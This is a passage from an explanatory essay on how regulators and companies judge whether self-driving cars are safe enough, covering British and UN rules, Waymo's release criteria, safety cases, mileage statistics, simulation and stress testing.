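In place of a target, the draft sets out ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. keep control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk;
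8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

The government chose behaviours partly because the public thinks in those terms. In six workshops it commissioned, participants found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous but could readily describe how such a driver behaves.

The principles apply to the speed at which Waymo's car approached the school queue in Santa Monica. The car obeyed the limit, but one assessor could say it was not responding to hazards proactively or showing consideration for children. Another could disagree, because the principles don't specify how slowly the car should have been going.

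Britain's driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. They intend to use it first for permits to run commercial pilots and later for full authorization. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane-keeping systems. The authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the national training program for driving examiners, which is much more demanding than passing an ordinary driving test.

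The government believes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will, collectively, be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible, but a machine needs much more varied testing than a person before anyone can rely on it. An examiner can learn a lot about a person in one drive, because human abilities tend to go together. If someone handles a busy roundabout well, the examiner can rely on them to notice a bus. The robotaxi that hit the back half of an articulated bus might have driven perfectly in a test that had no articulated buses.

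The draft also weakens one of the government's own commitments. According to the consultation, better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group, but under the draft principle vehicles need only avoid a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group. Koopman and Widen would allow no net transfer of risk onto vulnerable people, whereas the British wording appears to permit a proportionate transfer without defining what counts as proportionate.

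In its September *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), ITS UK supported the draft on behalf of the transport-technology industry but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

### The two UN instruments

A week after the British draft appeared, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted two instruments on automated driving. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and it covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member then starts its own process for adopting the text into national law, and a member that finds it cannot do so sends the UN a written explanation. The British government expected Regulation 185 to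 take effect in early 2027, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put the start about a month after adoption.

Both instruments require a system to be free of unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. To show this, a manufacturer needs four things:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for controlling risk from design to retirement, which auditors inspect;
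- credible test environments, including evidence that its simulator is accurate enough for the purpose;
- a safety case;
- in-service monitoring, with reports to the authorities on serious incidents and a recorder in each vehicle.

The draft's driving requirements are qualitative. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes a rule that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" and finds no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the texts rely more on management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The final changes kept that approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) lists mostly renumbering and punctuation, along with changes to data recording and to the rules on what a vehicle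 does when it cannot continue.

The UN is also preparing guidance on how to apply the careful-driver standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarizes a July proposal that would have each manufacturer explain how it defines such a driver. The manufacturer could use a reference driver model, a set of behaviours or a combination, and "no single approach is presumed better". One company could therefore choose Regulation 157's Japanese model and another the regulation's Fuzzy Safety Model, although the two models began braking roughly a second apart in the near-crashes that Olleja and colleagues studied. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

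According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a UN working party in January that the country's mandatory national standard starts from the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The standard takes effect on July 1, 2027, and covers both robotaxis and cars with a human backup. The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their systems are as safe as human drivers, provide an override and tell buyers about the system's limitations. If "human drivers" means average drivers, China requires less than Britain or the UN.

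### How a safety case works

A safety case begins with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones and supports each with evidence. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023), from the British engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, lists the evidence that a report to a regulator should contain, which covers the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the company's safety management. The report to the regulator should also contain an argument that this evidence, taken together, is enough to support the claim.

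Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain. One narrower claim is that the car safely passes stopped vehicles near schools. The company argues that the car slows to 10 mph beside any queue within 200 meters of a school at drop-off time, and can then stop in about 2.8 meters. As evidence, it provides maps of school locations, track tests with a child-sized dummy, simulations of children stepping out, and road logs of the car slowing down.

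A reviewer then looks for weaknesses. For example, the map may omit a school that opened last month, or a child may run out two meters ahead of the car. In response, the company can change the design, find more evidence, or accept the remaining risk and explain why it is tolerable. A company can produce a weak safety case by avoiding such problems, but a good reviewer will press it for answers.

The company in this example still had to choose numbers, such as 10 mph and 200 meters, and it has to decide how often a low-speed impact with a child is acceptable. With a safety case, the company sets these figures itself and has to defend them.

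A safety case can also include the other ways of measuring safety. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" acceptance criteria, which limit the system's risk as a whole, from "scenario-based" ones for particular situations. The manufacturer must define both kinds, show that the vehicle meets them and use evidence from the road to show that it still does. A limit on deaths per hour could be a global criterion, and a comparison with a modelled driver could be a scenario-based one. The manufacturer must also argue that unforeseen situations won't push the risk above the limit.

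### The American demand for objective tests

American law makes it hard to adopt behavioural principles or safety cases as federal vehicle standards. Congress requires those standards to be objective, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a company must be able to tell whether it complies without relying on an official's judgment.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told NHTSA in February that it supported the UN's Global Technical Regulation but that much of the text could not become a federal standard. It argued that nobody can yet measure a "competent and careful" driver, that state and local traffic laws often require judgment, and that an absolute ban on causing collisions does not account for the limits of sensors and brakes. It also said that rules about a company's internal processes do not set a minimum level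 of safety. The Alliance suggested that NHTSA could require safety cases through a separate regulation on documents and audits, without approving vehicles before sale.

Until better measurements exist, the Alliance would rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. This is a strange alternative, because unreasonable risk is no easier to measure than careful driving. One advantage is that American vehicle law already uses the phrase.

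In January 2025, NHTSA wrote that the data, methods and metrics for such performance standards "do not yet exist". The agency is now trying to develop some. It plans to identify "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. The agency will seek comments first and aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

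The competencies may resemble the British principles, and regulators in both countries want cars to stop obstructing emergency services. But a British assessor can use judgment, whereas an American test has to give the same result whoever runs it. A test for school buses might require a car approaching at 25 mph to stop behind a line in twenty runs out of twenty, and any manufacturer could run it and know whether its car passed. That test would not cover a bus half-hidden behind a truck unless NHTSA wrote another test, while a British assessor who saw the car drive past that bus could fail the car. The American approach works best for failures officials already know about, such as driving past school buses or into construction zones.

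### Waymo's twelve release criteria

In the meantime, developers decide for themselves when a system is ready. Waymo acknowledges in *Safe to deploy* (2025) that the industry has no consensus on how to make that decision. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) published the company's own approval guidelines in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* for others to adapt. Waymo reviews each new combination of hardware and software against twelve criteria.

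| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it would do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test for each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver |
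| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Scores in set scenarios and performance on the road |
| Vulnerable road users | Encounters with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations with a high potential for injury |
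| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after mitigation |
| Field safety | New dangers that appear in service |

Several of these criteria are numerical. For collision avoidance, Waymo groups similar scenarios and scores the car in each scenario as better than, equal to or worse than a reference driver such as NIEON. Each group needs a minimum overall score. If the car did better in 30 scenarios out of 100 and worse in 10, the net result would be positive, and the group might pass. A court would still ask about the 10 scenarios in which an attentive driver would have done better.

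Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation but does not include them in the guidelines. Favarò and colleagues write that industry and regulators will have to agree on which measures to combine, and then on minimum benchmarks. Waymo currently has no formula for combining the twelve results and weighs them qualitatively. No criterion automatically takes priority, though a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release.

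Three levels of company staff take part in the decision. Specialists who own each method report the results and suggest targets, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. A separate team within the company writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

The board can also approve a release with conditions. It can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, introduce the software to a few cars at a time, limit the fleet's total mileage or allow more miles in one city than in another. Suppose engineers think new software will cause a serious injury somewhere between once in a million miles and once in ten million. A limit of 500,000 miles keeps the expected number of serious injuries to at most 0.5 while they learn more about the actual rate. Limiting mileage is a sensible way to limit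 total harm, but it doesn't reduce the danger to a pedestrian crossing in front of one of the cars.

Waymo's freeway service shows the strength and the weakness of this system. Monitoring let the company pause the service after the incursions in May, but whoever approved the cars' return either missed the remaining problem or accepted it, and outsiders can't tell which because the targets are private.

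### Who decides what is unreasonable

Critics can fairly object that "unreasonable risk" then means whatever the company and its assessor agree it means. Some of the proposed UN guidance is close to circular. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes a draft from SAE International under which a problem that appears in service would be an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. The summary includes no threshold for frequency or severity.

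The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) raised the same objection to the draft of the EU's 2022 regulation, which let manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. It wanted the authorities to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers to show that they met it. It also thought that in-service monitoring relied too heavily on manufacturers' goodwill, and recalled "Dieselgate", in which Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests. It proposed letting independent researchers collect the same raw vehicle data as the manufacturer. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) similarly argues that engineers can establish what is technically possible, but that regulation should define the acceptable risk, with the public involved.

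Defenders of safety cases reply that audits and monitoring make it harder for a company to rely on a weak one. Under the UN rules, an authority can question the company's simulations, demand more evidence and run its own tests. Under another of the draft explanations, a company whose system helped to cause a collision during approval testing would have to find the root cause and show that it had dealt with it. Monitoring can then check the company's predictions. Suppose a safety case predicts one injury crash per two million miles, and the fleet has ten such crashes in its first five million miles. If the prediction were right, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in 3,000, so the company would have to admit that its safety case was wrong.

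This is a strong check on whether a company's actual risk matches its prediction, at least for crashes common enough to count, but it doesn't stop a company from openly predicting too much risk and then delivering it. An auditor can confirm that the company followed its procedures, but the company sets its own risk target as part of those procedures.

The check also depends on assessors who understand the system. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that no jurisdiction yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN text expects. The Alliance has an interest in lighter oversight, but its claim is plausible because the rules are so new. The Alliance also asked for protection from having internal safety analyses used as admissions in lawsuits. Carmakers probably wouldn't worry about this if they thought safety cases had no substance, but the same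 worry could lead them to write less candid ones.

Regulators could close much of the gap without setting a number themselves by requiring every company to file its targets before release, including separate targets for children and other people outside the car. If two companies filed very different targets for the same streets, the regulator could then ask the one with the weaker target to justify it.

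## Estimating risk before release from road miles and simulation

A company that files a target for deaths per hour still has to show, before release, that its cars meet it. Test driving alone cannot show this if the target is close to the European figure of 10<sup>-7</sup>, which comes from accident data for existing vehicles. Simulation can help by replacing the death rate, which nobody can measure in advance, with several quantities that engineers can estimate, though the least accurate estimate limits the accuracy of the result.

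### The rule of three

Assume that deaths caused by a fleet occur independently, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of no deaths in n hours is then e<sup>−rn</sup>, which is about 5 percent when rn is 3. A fleet with a true rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5 percent chance of driving n hours without a death. So after n hours with no deaths, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

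To bring that bound down to 10<sup>-7</sup>, a company needs 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. A trial of 100 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year would take 180 years.

The number of hours required depends on how much confidence the regulator wants. The safety standard ISO 21448 sets no confidence level, and Betschinske and colleagues point out that its worked example uses 67 percent. That would reduce the requirement to about 11 million hours, but a fleet whose risk is exactly at the limit would have a one-in-three chance of a clean record. At 99 percent confidence, the requirement rises to 46 million hours.

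A test that allows no deaths also fails many systems that are safer than the limit. A fleet twice as safe as the limit would have only a 22 percent chance of getting through 30 million hours without a death, and a fleet ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four. The company could instead plan a 47-million-hour test that allows one death, but it has to choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans for 30 million hours and extends the test only when somebody dies, a fleet at the limit gets a second chance, and its probability of passing rises from 5 percent to nearly 8 percent. Betschinske and colleagues compare such extensions to p-hacking.

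### From 1.3 million miles to 271 million

The best-known version of this calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. It compared driverless cars with American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

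Estimating the fleet's own death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a benchmark. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the same hundred cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take about 400 years. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of their report. They concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety".

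Google's project became Waymo, which had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026. That is about 200 times the project's earlier total and just under RAND's 275 million. Waymo writes that this is still too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths in the places where it operates. RAND's figure also assumes no fatal crashes, and a single one, even if somebody else caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo's total is also well short of the European figure, since it comes to 9 million hours at an average of 30 mph, or 18 million at 15 mph.

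Waymo drove those miles after releasing the cars, so they could not have informed the original release decision. They could support releasing a later version if what engineers learned from earlier versions still applies.

### New software on an old record

Waymo's published crash rates combine all of its software and hardware versions. The company says that dividing the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics, and that researchers also combine systems from several manufacturers when they study automatic emergency braking. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring how the service has affected road safety so far, but it is less useful for deciding whether to approve the next software release.

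A fleet that drives five million miles a week and replaces its software every eight weeks accumulates 40 million miles on each version. If there are no deaths, the rule of three puts the upper bound at one death per 13 million miles, more than 20 times the European limit at 30 mph. Miles from older versions count towards the estimate only if the new version drives at least as well, and Betschinske and colleagues warn that small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly.

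A December 2025 post to a mailing list of safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, describes the mileage calculation as a best case in which nothing changes, so all the evidence is certainly relevant. Its author prefers to ask how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already had, since nobody builds a car without taking precautions first. The author finds that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it, so strong claims remain hard to prove this way too.

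Engineers' initial estimate of the chance of a fault can determine whether a new version passes. For example, engineers might think there is a 90 percent chance that the version matches its predecessor, which causes one death per 600 million miles, and a 10 percent chance that a hidden fault raises the rate to one per 30 million. On average they would expect one death per 207 million miles, which is worse than the European limit of one per 300 million. After 40 million miles without a death, the chance of a fault drops to 3 percent and the expected rate improves to one per 380 million, so the version passes. If the engineers had started with a 50 percent chance of a fault, the same 40 million miles would leave a 22 percent chance of one and an expected rate of one death per 116 million miles, so the version would fail.

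Betschinske and colleagues say there is no standard method for choosing the starting odds. They recommend initially treating every possible rate as equally likely, which again requires 30 million hours. The Jeffreys prior, another common convention, gives more initial weight to low rates and reduces the requirement to about 19 million hours without additional evidence.

### Inferring deaths from milder crashes

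Injuries and minor crashes are common enough to count. When the RAND report appeared, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Bishop reasoned that seat belts and airbags keep most crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. A hundred cars could drive the necessary million miles in a year.

The simplest way to estimate deaths from the number of injuries is to apply the ratio for human drivers, but this almost certainly overstates the danger of Waymo's cars. American roads in 2013 had about one death for every 71 reported injuries. Waymo's cars had been in about 183 injury crashes by June 2026, which at that ratio suggests two or three deaths. But police classed only three of those crashes as causing a serious injury or worse, while human drivers would have had about 58. The ratio is also based on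 injured people instead of crashes, and it includes fast rural roads where Waymo does not drive.

It also assumes that robotaxis have the same kinds of crashes as human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types between the two groups. This method works for every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, including those that do not publish their mileage, but it cannot measure how often either group crashes. By Waymo's own figures, its injury crashes at intersections are 96 percent below the human benchmark, while its rear-end injury crashes are only 48 percent below. As a result, rear-end collisions, which seldom kill anyone on city streets, make up about half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with a sixth for human drivers.

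Estimating deaths from minor crashes can also produce too low a number. If software fails to recognize some object, the car may hit it without braking at all, and a fleet with that fault could have few minor crashes and several fatal ones. Using a separate ratio for each type of crash helps correct for a known change in the mix of crashes, but not for a failure that human drivers never had. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, so its injury record on city streets is weak evidence of how often a crash at 65 mph would kill.

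Near misses are more common still, and engineers can use them to estimate collision rates through extreme value analysis. Hydrologists use the same method to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. Engineers record how close the car came to other vehicles, fit a curve to the closest approaches and extend it to a gap of zero. Betschinske and colleagues report that Åsljung and colleagues applied this to ordinary driving and got collision rates consistent with traffic statistics, from far less driving than a direct count would need. But the estimates changed considerably depending on how they measured closeness. The method also gives only a collision rate, so the company still needs a ratio of deaths to collisions to estimate the death rate.

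### Weighting simulated scenarios by frequency

In the official guidance on the European regulation, Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to estimate residual risk before release. A company can simulate scenarios and weight each one by how often it occurs, replay whole driving logs through new software, or split a failure into parts and test each one separately on the road.

For weighted simulation, the company lists the scenarios its cars will meet and runs each one many times with different speeds, gaps and sensor errors. The scenario's contribution to the death rate is

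frequency per hour × chance of a collision × chance of death in a collision.

If a dangerous kind of cut-in happens once per 1,000 hours, the simulated car collides in 2 percent of runs, and 0.1 percent of those collisions kill someone, the estimated risk is 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> deaths per hour. That is a fifth of the European limit. The table shows how this result changes if the estimates are wrong.

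| | First estimate | Cut-in five times commoner | All three inputs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours between cut-ins | 1,000 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of a collision | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of death in a collision | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Deaths per hour | 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> | 10<sup>-7</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>-7</sup> |
| Share of the limit | 20% | 100% | 160% |

If cut-ins are five times more common than the company thought, they use up the whole risk limit, leaving no room for risk from pedestrians, junctions or sensor failures. This could easily happen if the company measured cut-ins in one city and launched in another.

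Still, each input is far easier to estimate than the death rate. In 10,000 hours of driving, the company would expect ten of these cut-ins, enough to estimate their frequency to within about a factor of two. Ten thousand simulated runs would produce about 200 collisions, enough to estimate the collision rate to within 15 percent if the simulation is accurate. The estimate of the chance of death is the weakest of the three. Ciuffo and colleagues note that data on the most severe crashes are scarce and that databases record severity in different ways.

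A scenario missing from the list adds nothing to the total, however dangerous it is. By the rule of three, a type of event that never appeared in 100,000 hours of recordings could still happen as often as once in 33,000 hours. If one such event in 300 killed someone, that type alone would reach the limit. Researchers have developed measures of how completely a set of scenarios covers real driving, but Betschinske and colleagues found no agreed threshold for sufficient coverage.

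Gaps also remain within a scenario, because engineers can simulate only some of the possible speeds and distances. A car that stops safely for a pedestrian 20 or 22 meters away may still fail to stop for one at 21 meters, because software does not always respond smoothly to small changes.

### Replaying logs and splitting failures

A company can avoid having to list scenarios by running the new software on logs of complete trips. It estimates how often and how severely the car would have crashed, and compares those estimates with figures for human drivers. It can also find moments when the car nearly failed a test and vary the speeds and distances to create new simulated scenarios.

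Replaying recorded drives is the most natural way to check a software update, because the company can reuse millions of miles overnight. New hardware is harder to check this way, because cameras with a different resolution or mounting position would have recorded different data, and even the vehicle's vibration can affect a sensor. Betschinske and colleagues found a 2021 press release advertising a way to convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but they found no public description of how it worked. Replay is also limited to events that were recorded. If nobody steps out from behind a bus in the logs, replay can't test how the new software would respond.

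Measuring the parts of a failure separately can greatly reduce the amount of road testing needed. If a car misses a pedestrian only when its camera and its lidar (a laser scanner) both fail, and each fails independently once in 10,000 encounters, the car would miss a pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. The company would need 300 million encounters with no missed pedestrian to show that combined rate directly, but only about 37,000 with no miss by either sensor to show each sensor's rate separately. The 37,000 includes a small allowance for combining two uncertain results.

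This calculation assumes that the two sensors fail independently. Suppose that heavy fog makes both sensors fail in one encounter per million. The car then misses about one pedestrian in a million, a hundred times the calculated rate, and 37,000 encounters would probably not include any of that fog. Statistical models can account for shared causes of failure, but only if someone knows enough about the sensors to identify those causes first.

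Engineers can also divide the path from a failure to a death into steps, such as those that follow a false stop, instead of dividing the machine into parts. If another vehicle is close behind in one false stop out of 10, its driver fails to avoid a collision one time in five, and one such collision in 100 is fatal, then one false stop in 5,000 kills someone. The European limit would then allow one false stop per 2,000 hours, which a company could demonstrate by driving 6,000 hours without one. A company that sensibly gave false stops only a hundredth of its total risk would need 600,000 hours, which is still a lot of driving but only a fiftieth of 30 million hours. The conditional probabilities again come from human traffic, and a car that tends to stop in odd places may change them.

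### Importance sampling

Weighted simulation becomes slow when the software is good. If a simulated car crashes once in several million runs, most of the computing time is spent simulating safe driving. Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulation, then corrects the risk estimate for that change.

The correction multiplies each crash by the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the simulation. If a hard cut-in occurs in one real trip out of 1,000 and the simulator puts it in half of all trips, each resulting crash counts as 0.001 ÷ 0.5, or one five-hundredth of a crash. The estimate is the same on average as in an ordinary simulation but stabilizes after far fewer runs.

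Choosing which events to make more common is difficult in traffic, where several drivers can each do many things at any moment. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) describes a neural network trained to choose. The simulated drivers behave normally most of the time, but at selected moments one of them makes a hostile move with a probability the network has learned. Almost nothing that happens in traffic is relevant to a crash, so the researchers discarded the uneventful moments before training. In one experiment this removed more than 99 percent of the data, and a network trained on all the data learned nothing useful.

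In 400-meter tests on a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed about once in 300 tests among the hostile drivers, compared with once in six million in normal traffic. Feng and colleagues needed 91,000 tests (roughly 23,000 simulated miles) to estimate the crash rate to within about 30 percent, instead of 190 million tests (47 million miles). That is about 2,100 times faster, and they report speed-ups of between 1,000 and 100,000 times across their experiments. After weighting, crash types and impact speeds also agreed with those from normal simulated traffic. They later tested a real Lincoln sedan on two tracks, where it responded to virtual cars controlled in the same way.

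The 30 percent measures how precisely the shortcut reproduces the full simulation's result, not how well the simulation matches a real highway. If simulated drivers left twice the usual gap, the shortcut would still produce a crash rate 2,100 times faster, but the rate would be wrong. The rate also covers crashes of all kinds, so a company would still have to work out how many are fatal.

The method can go wrong by itself too. When Feng and colleagues trained the drivers with a more conventional procedure, the test environment underestimated the crash rate. A system may have a weakness that the hostile drivers seldom exploit, and the estimate will look low and stable until one of them happens to find it. (A company that only wants to find weaknesses can skip the weighting, but then it learns nothing about how often they matter.)

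Betschinske and colleagues found no published attempt to do the same on real roads by sending test cars to the worst junctions and weighting the results. This would be difficult because describing a real route mathematically takes many variables, and a junction where the car has often failed may not be the cause of the failures. They reviewed ten ways of reducing test driving and concluded that none is both fully developed and widely accepted, and that none can entirely replace road testing.

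### When to believe a simulation

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between what happens in a simulated test and in the same test on a real road. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (Humnabadkar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to small differences in sensor noise, weather and traffic behaviour.

Sensors are the hardest part to simulate. Many simulators avoid the problem by giving the driving software a list of nearby objects and their exact positions, which tests its decisions but not its perception. Assuming Waymo's car in Santa Monica braked at a steady 7 m/s², braking 0.2 seconds later would have raised the speed at which it hit the girl from just under 6 mph to about 12 mph. A simulation in which the car detects a child 0.2 seconds too soon could therefore halve the predicted impact speed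 and remove much of the predicted harm.

Weather also makes risk harder to estimate before release. Humnabadkar and colleagues report that AI driving models that combine images with language lose 15 to 25 percent of their performance in heavy rain and 20 to 30 percent in poor light. A company can test for such losses in simulation only if the simulated rain affects the cameras as real rain does.

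Simulated road users also have to react to the robotaxi. In a replayed log, the car behind follows its recorded path, so if the new software brakes earlier than the old, that car can hit the robotaxi and the simulation reports a crash that a real driver might have avoided. Simulated drivers who always give way cause the opposite error by making a robotaxi that forces its way into traffic look safe. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), a study of simulated rain, describes a stricter test of simulated traffic, developed by a project called Neural NDE. The traffic must match real traffic not only in speeds, following distances and yielding, but also in near misses and the rate, type and severity of crashes.

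Finally, someone has to compare the simulation with real events. About a third of the European guidance covers whether a company's simulation tools are credible. It separates verification, which checks that the software does what its designers intended, from validation, which checks it against reality. Validation is easy to do badly. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* describes a study in which engineers ran the same planning and control software in CARLA, a widely used simulator, and on a real road. They used two correlation measures to compare how closely the simulated and real signals for steering, sideways error and acceleration rose and fell together. These correlations can be nearly perfect even when the simulated car drifts half as far from its path as the real one. One of the measures, the maximum cross-correlation, is also unaffected by a constant delay, so the 0.2 seconds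 that doubled the impact speed in Santa Monica would not lower the score. An approval authority needs the errors reported in meters, seconds and miles per hour.

The most useful check would be for a company to publish its predicted crash rates before release and its actual rates afterwards. In its public data, Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, not with its own predictions. Its roughly 183 injury crashes are enough to estimate its overall injury rate to within about 15 percent, so a prediction wrong by a factor of two would be obvious. If the simulator predicted injuries poorly, that would be a strong reason to reject its estimate of deaths, though predicting injuries well would not prove that estimate correct.

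## Stress testing and the foreseeable hazard

Even a good estimate of the crash rate can miss a hazard nobody has thought of. Stress testing searches for conditions in which a system fails, regardless of how often they occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks. Weighted simulation is used for the second task.

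Negligence law requires people to guard only against dangers that a reasonable person would have foreseen, which is why the company in *Blyth* was not liable for damage caused by a record frost. The European Commission's 2022 regulation applies the same idea by requiring a driving system to cope with "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its operational design domain. The regulation lists some scenarios, and the manufacturer must generate the rest from speeds, distances and other values that are foreseeable even if no database has recorded them, and document how it did so. This goes further than *Blyth*, which considered only past experience, so whether a manufacturer should have foreseen a hazard depends partly on how thoroughly its engineers searched for hazards.

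### Hazard lists, combinations and broken parts

Engineers usually start with expert hazard analysis. In a version that came from the chemical industry, a group asks what would happen if each of the system's functions came too late, too strongly, at the wrong moment or not at all. Emergency braking when nothing is in the way, for example, can cause a rear-end collision. The method needs no crash data, so a company can use it before it has built a car, but it finds only the hazards the group can imagine.

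Some failures happen only when several conditions occur together, such as a low sun, a wet road and a white truck. The European regulation suggests combining road layout, weather, blocked views and the behaviour of other road users. Ten such factors with five settings each give almost 10 million combinations. Testers can cover every pair of settings in a few dozen runs, but they may miss a failure that occurs only when three settings combine.

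Testers can also cause faults on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. They freeze a camera image, delay a radar reading or cut a data link while the car is moving, then check that the car detects the fault and stops safely. *White paper* (2026), which is about adapting civilian research for defence, describes OpenSBT, an open-source tool that searches for failures in automatic emergency braking. Researchers have extended it to generate fault-injection tests. The paper suggests using the same kind of search to find out when jammed or false GPS signals would make a drone's navigation fail.

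### A pedestrian and a parked van

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s (22 mph). It takes 0.1 seconds to start braking and another 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s², as the European regulation assumes, so it stops in 10.8 meters. A van is parked at the curb, 1 meter from the car's path. A pedestrian crosses just beyond the van at 1.5 m/s and needs two seconds to get from the curb to the car's path. The car brakes as soon as a camera in the middle of its front can see her past the van.

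The search varies how far beyond the van she crosses and when she leaves the curb. The table shows the car's speed when its front hits her. Times count back from the moment the car would reach her if it did not brake.

| She leaves the curb | Right beside the van | 1 m beyond it | 2 m beyond it | 3 m beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 s before | Car passes first | Car passes first | Car passes first | Car passes first |
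| 2.0 s before | 16 mph | 12 mph | 7 mph | Car stops |
| 2.4 s before | 3 mph | Car stops | Car stops | Car stops |

The car can still hit her if she crosses 3 meters beyond the van, although the last column suggests that it won't. If she leaves the curb 1.8 seconds before, which falls between two rows of the table, the car hits her at 6 mph. It would have passed just ahead of her if it had not braked. A finer grid would find this collision but would need many more runs. A better search measures how close each run came to a collision and tries more cases like the closest ones.

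### Rewarding an algorithm for collisions

A real encounter has far more than two variables, and many of them change from moment to moment. In adaptive stress testing, an algorithm that learns by trial and error searches for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. At each step, the algorithm chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how much error to add to the car's measurements of their position and speed. If a run ended without a collision, the algorithm lost 10,000 points, plus 1,000 for every meter between the car and the nearest pedestrian. It also lost points for unusual pedestrian movements and large sensor errors, so it scored highest by finding the collision that required the least unusual behavior. The algorithm found collisions by exploiting a flaw in the car's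 deliberately simple software, which ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road.

Researchers first used adaptive stress testing on a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, extended it to look for failures that one system has and another does not. An engineer could use this version to search a software update for crashes that the old release would have avoided. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies the method to ships, where the algorithm can also control the simulated weather.

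### The two Michigan tests

A two-part study from October 2026 combined a set of hard cases with an estimate of the crash rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that an outside body could run without seeing a company's software. *Part II* (2026) gives the results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, and for a Tesla.

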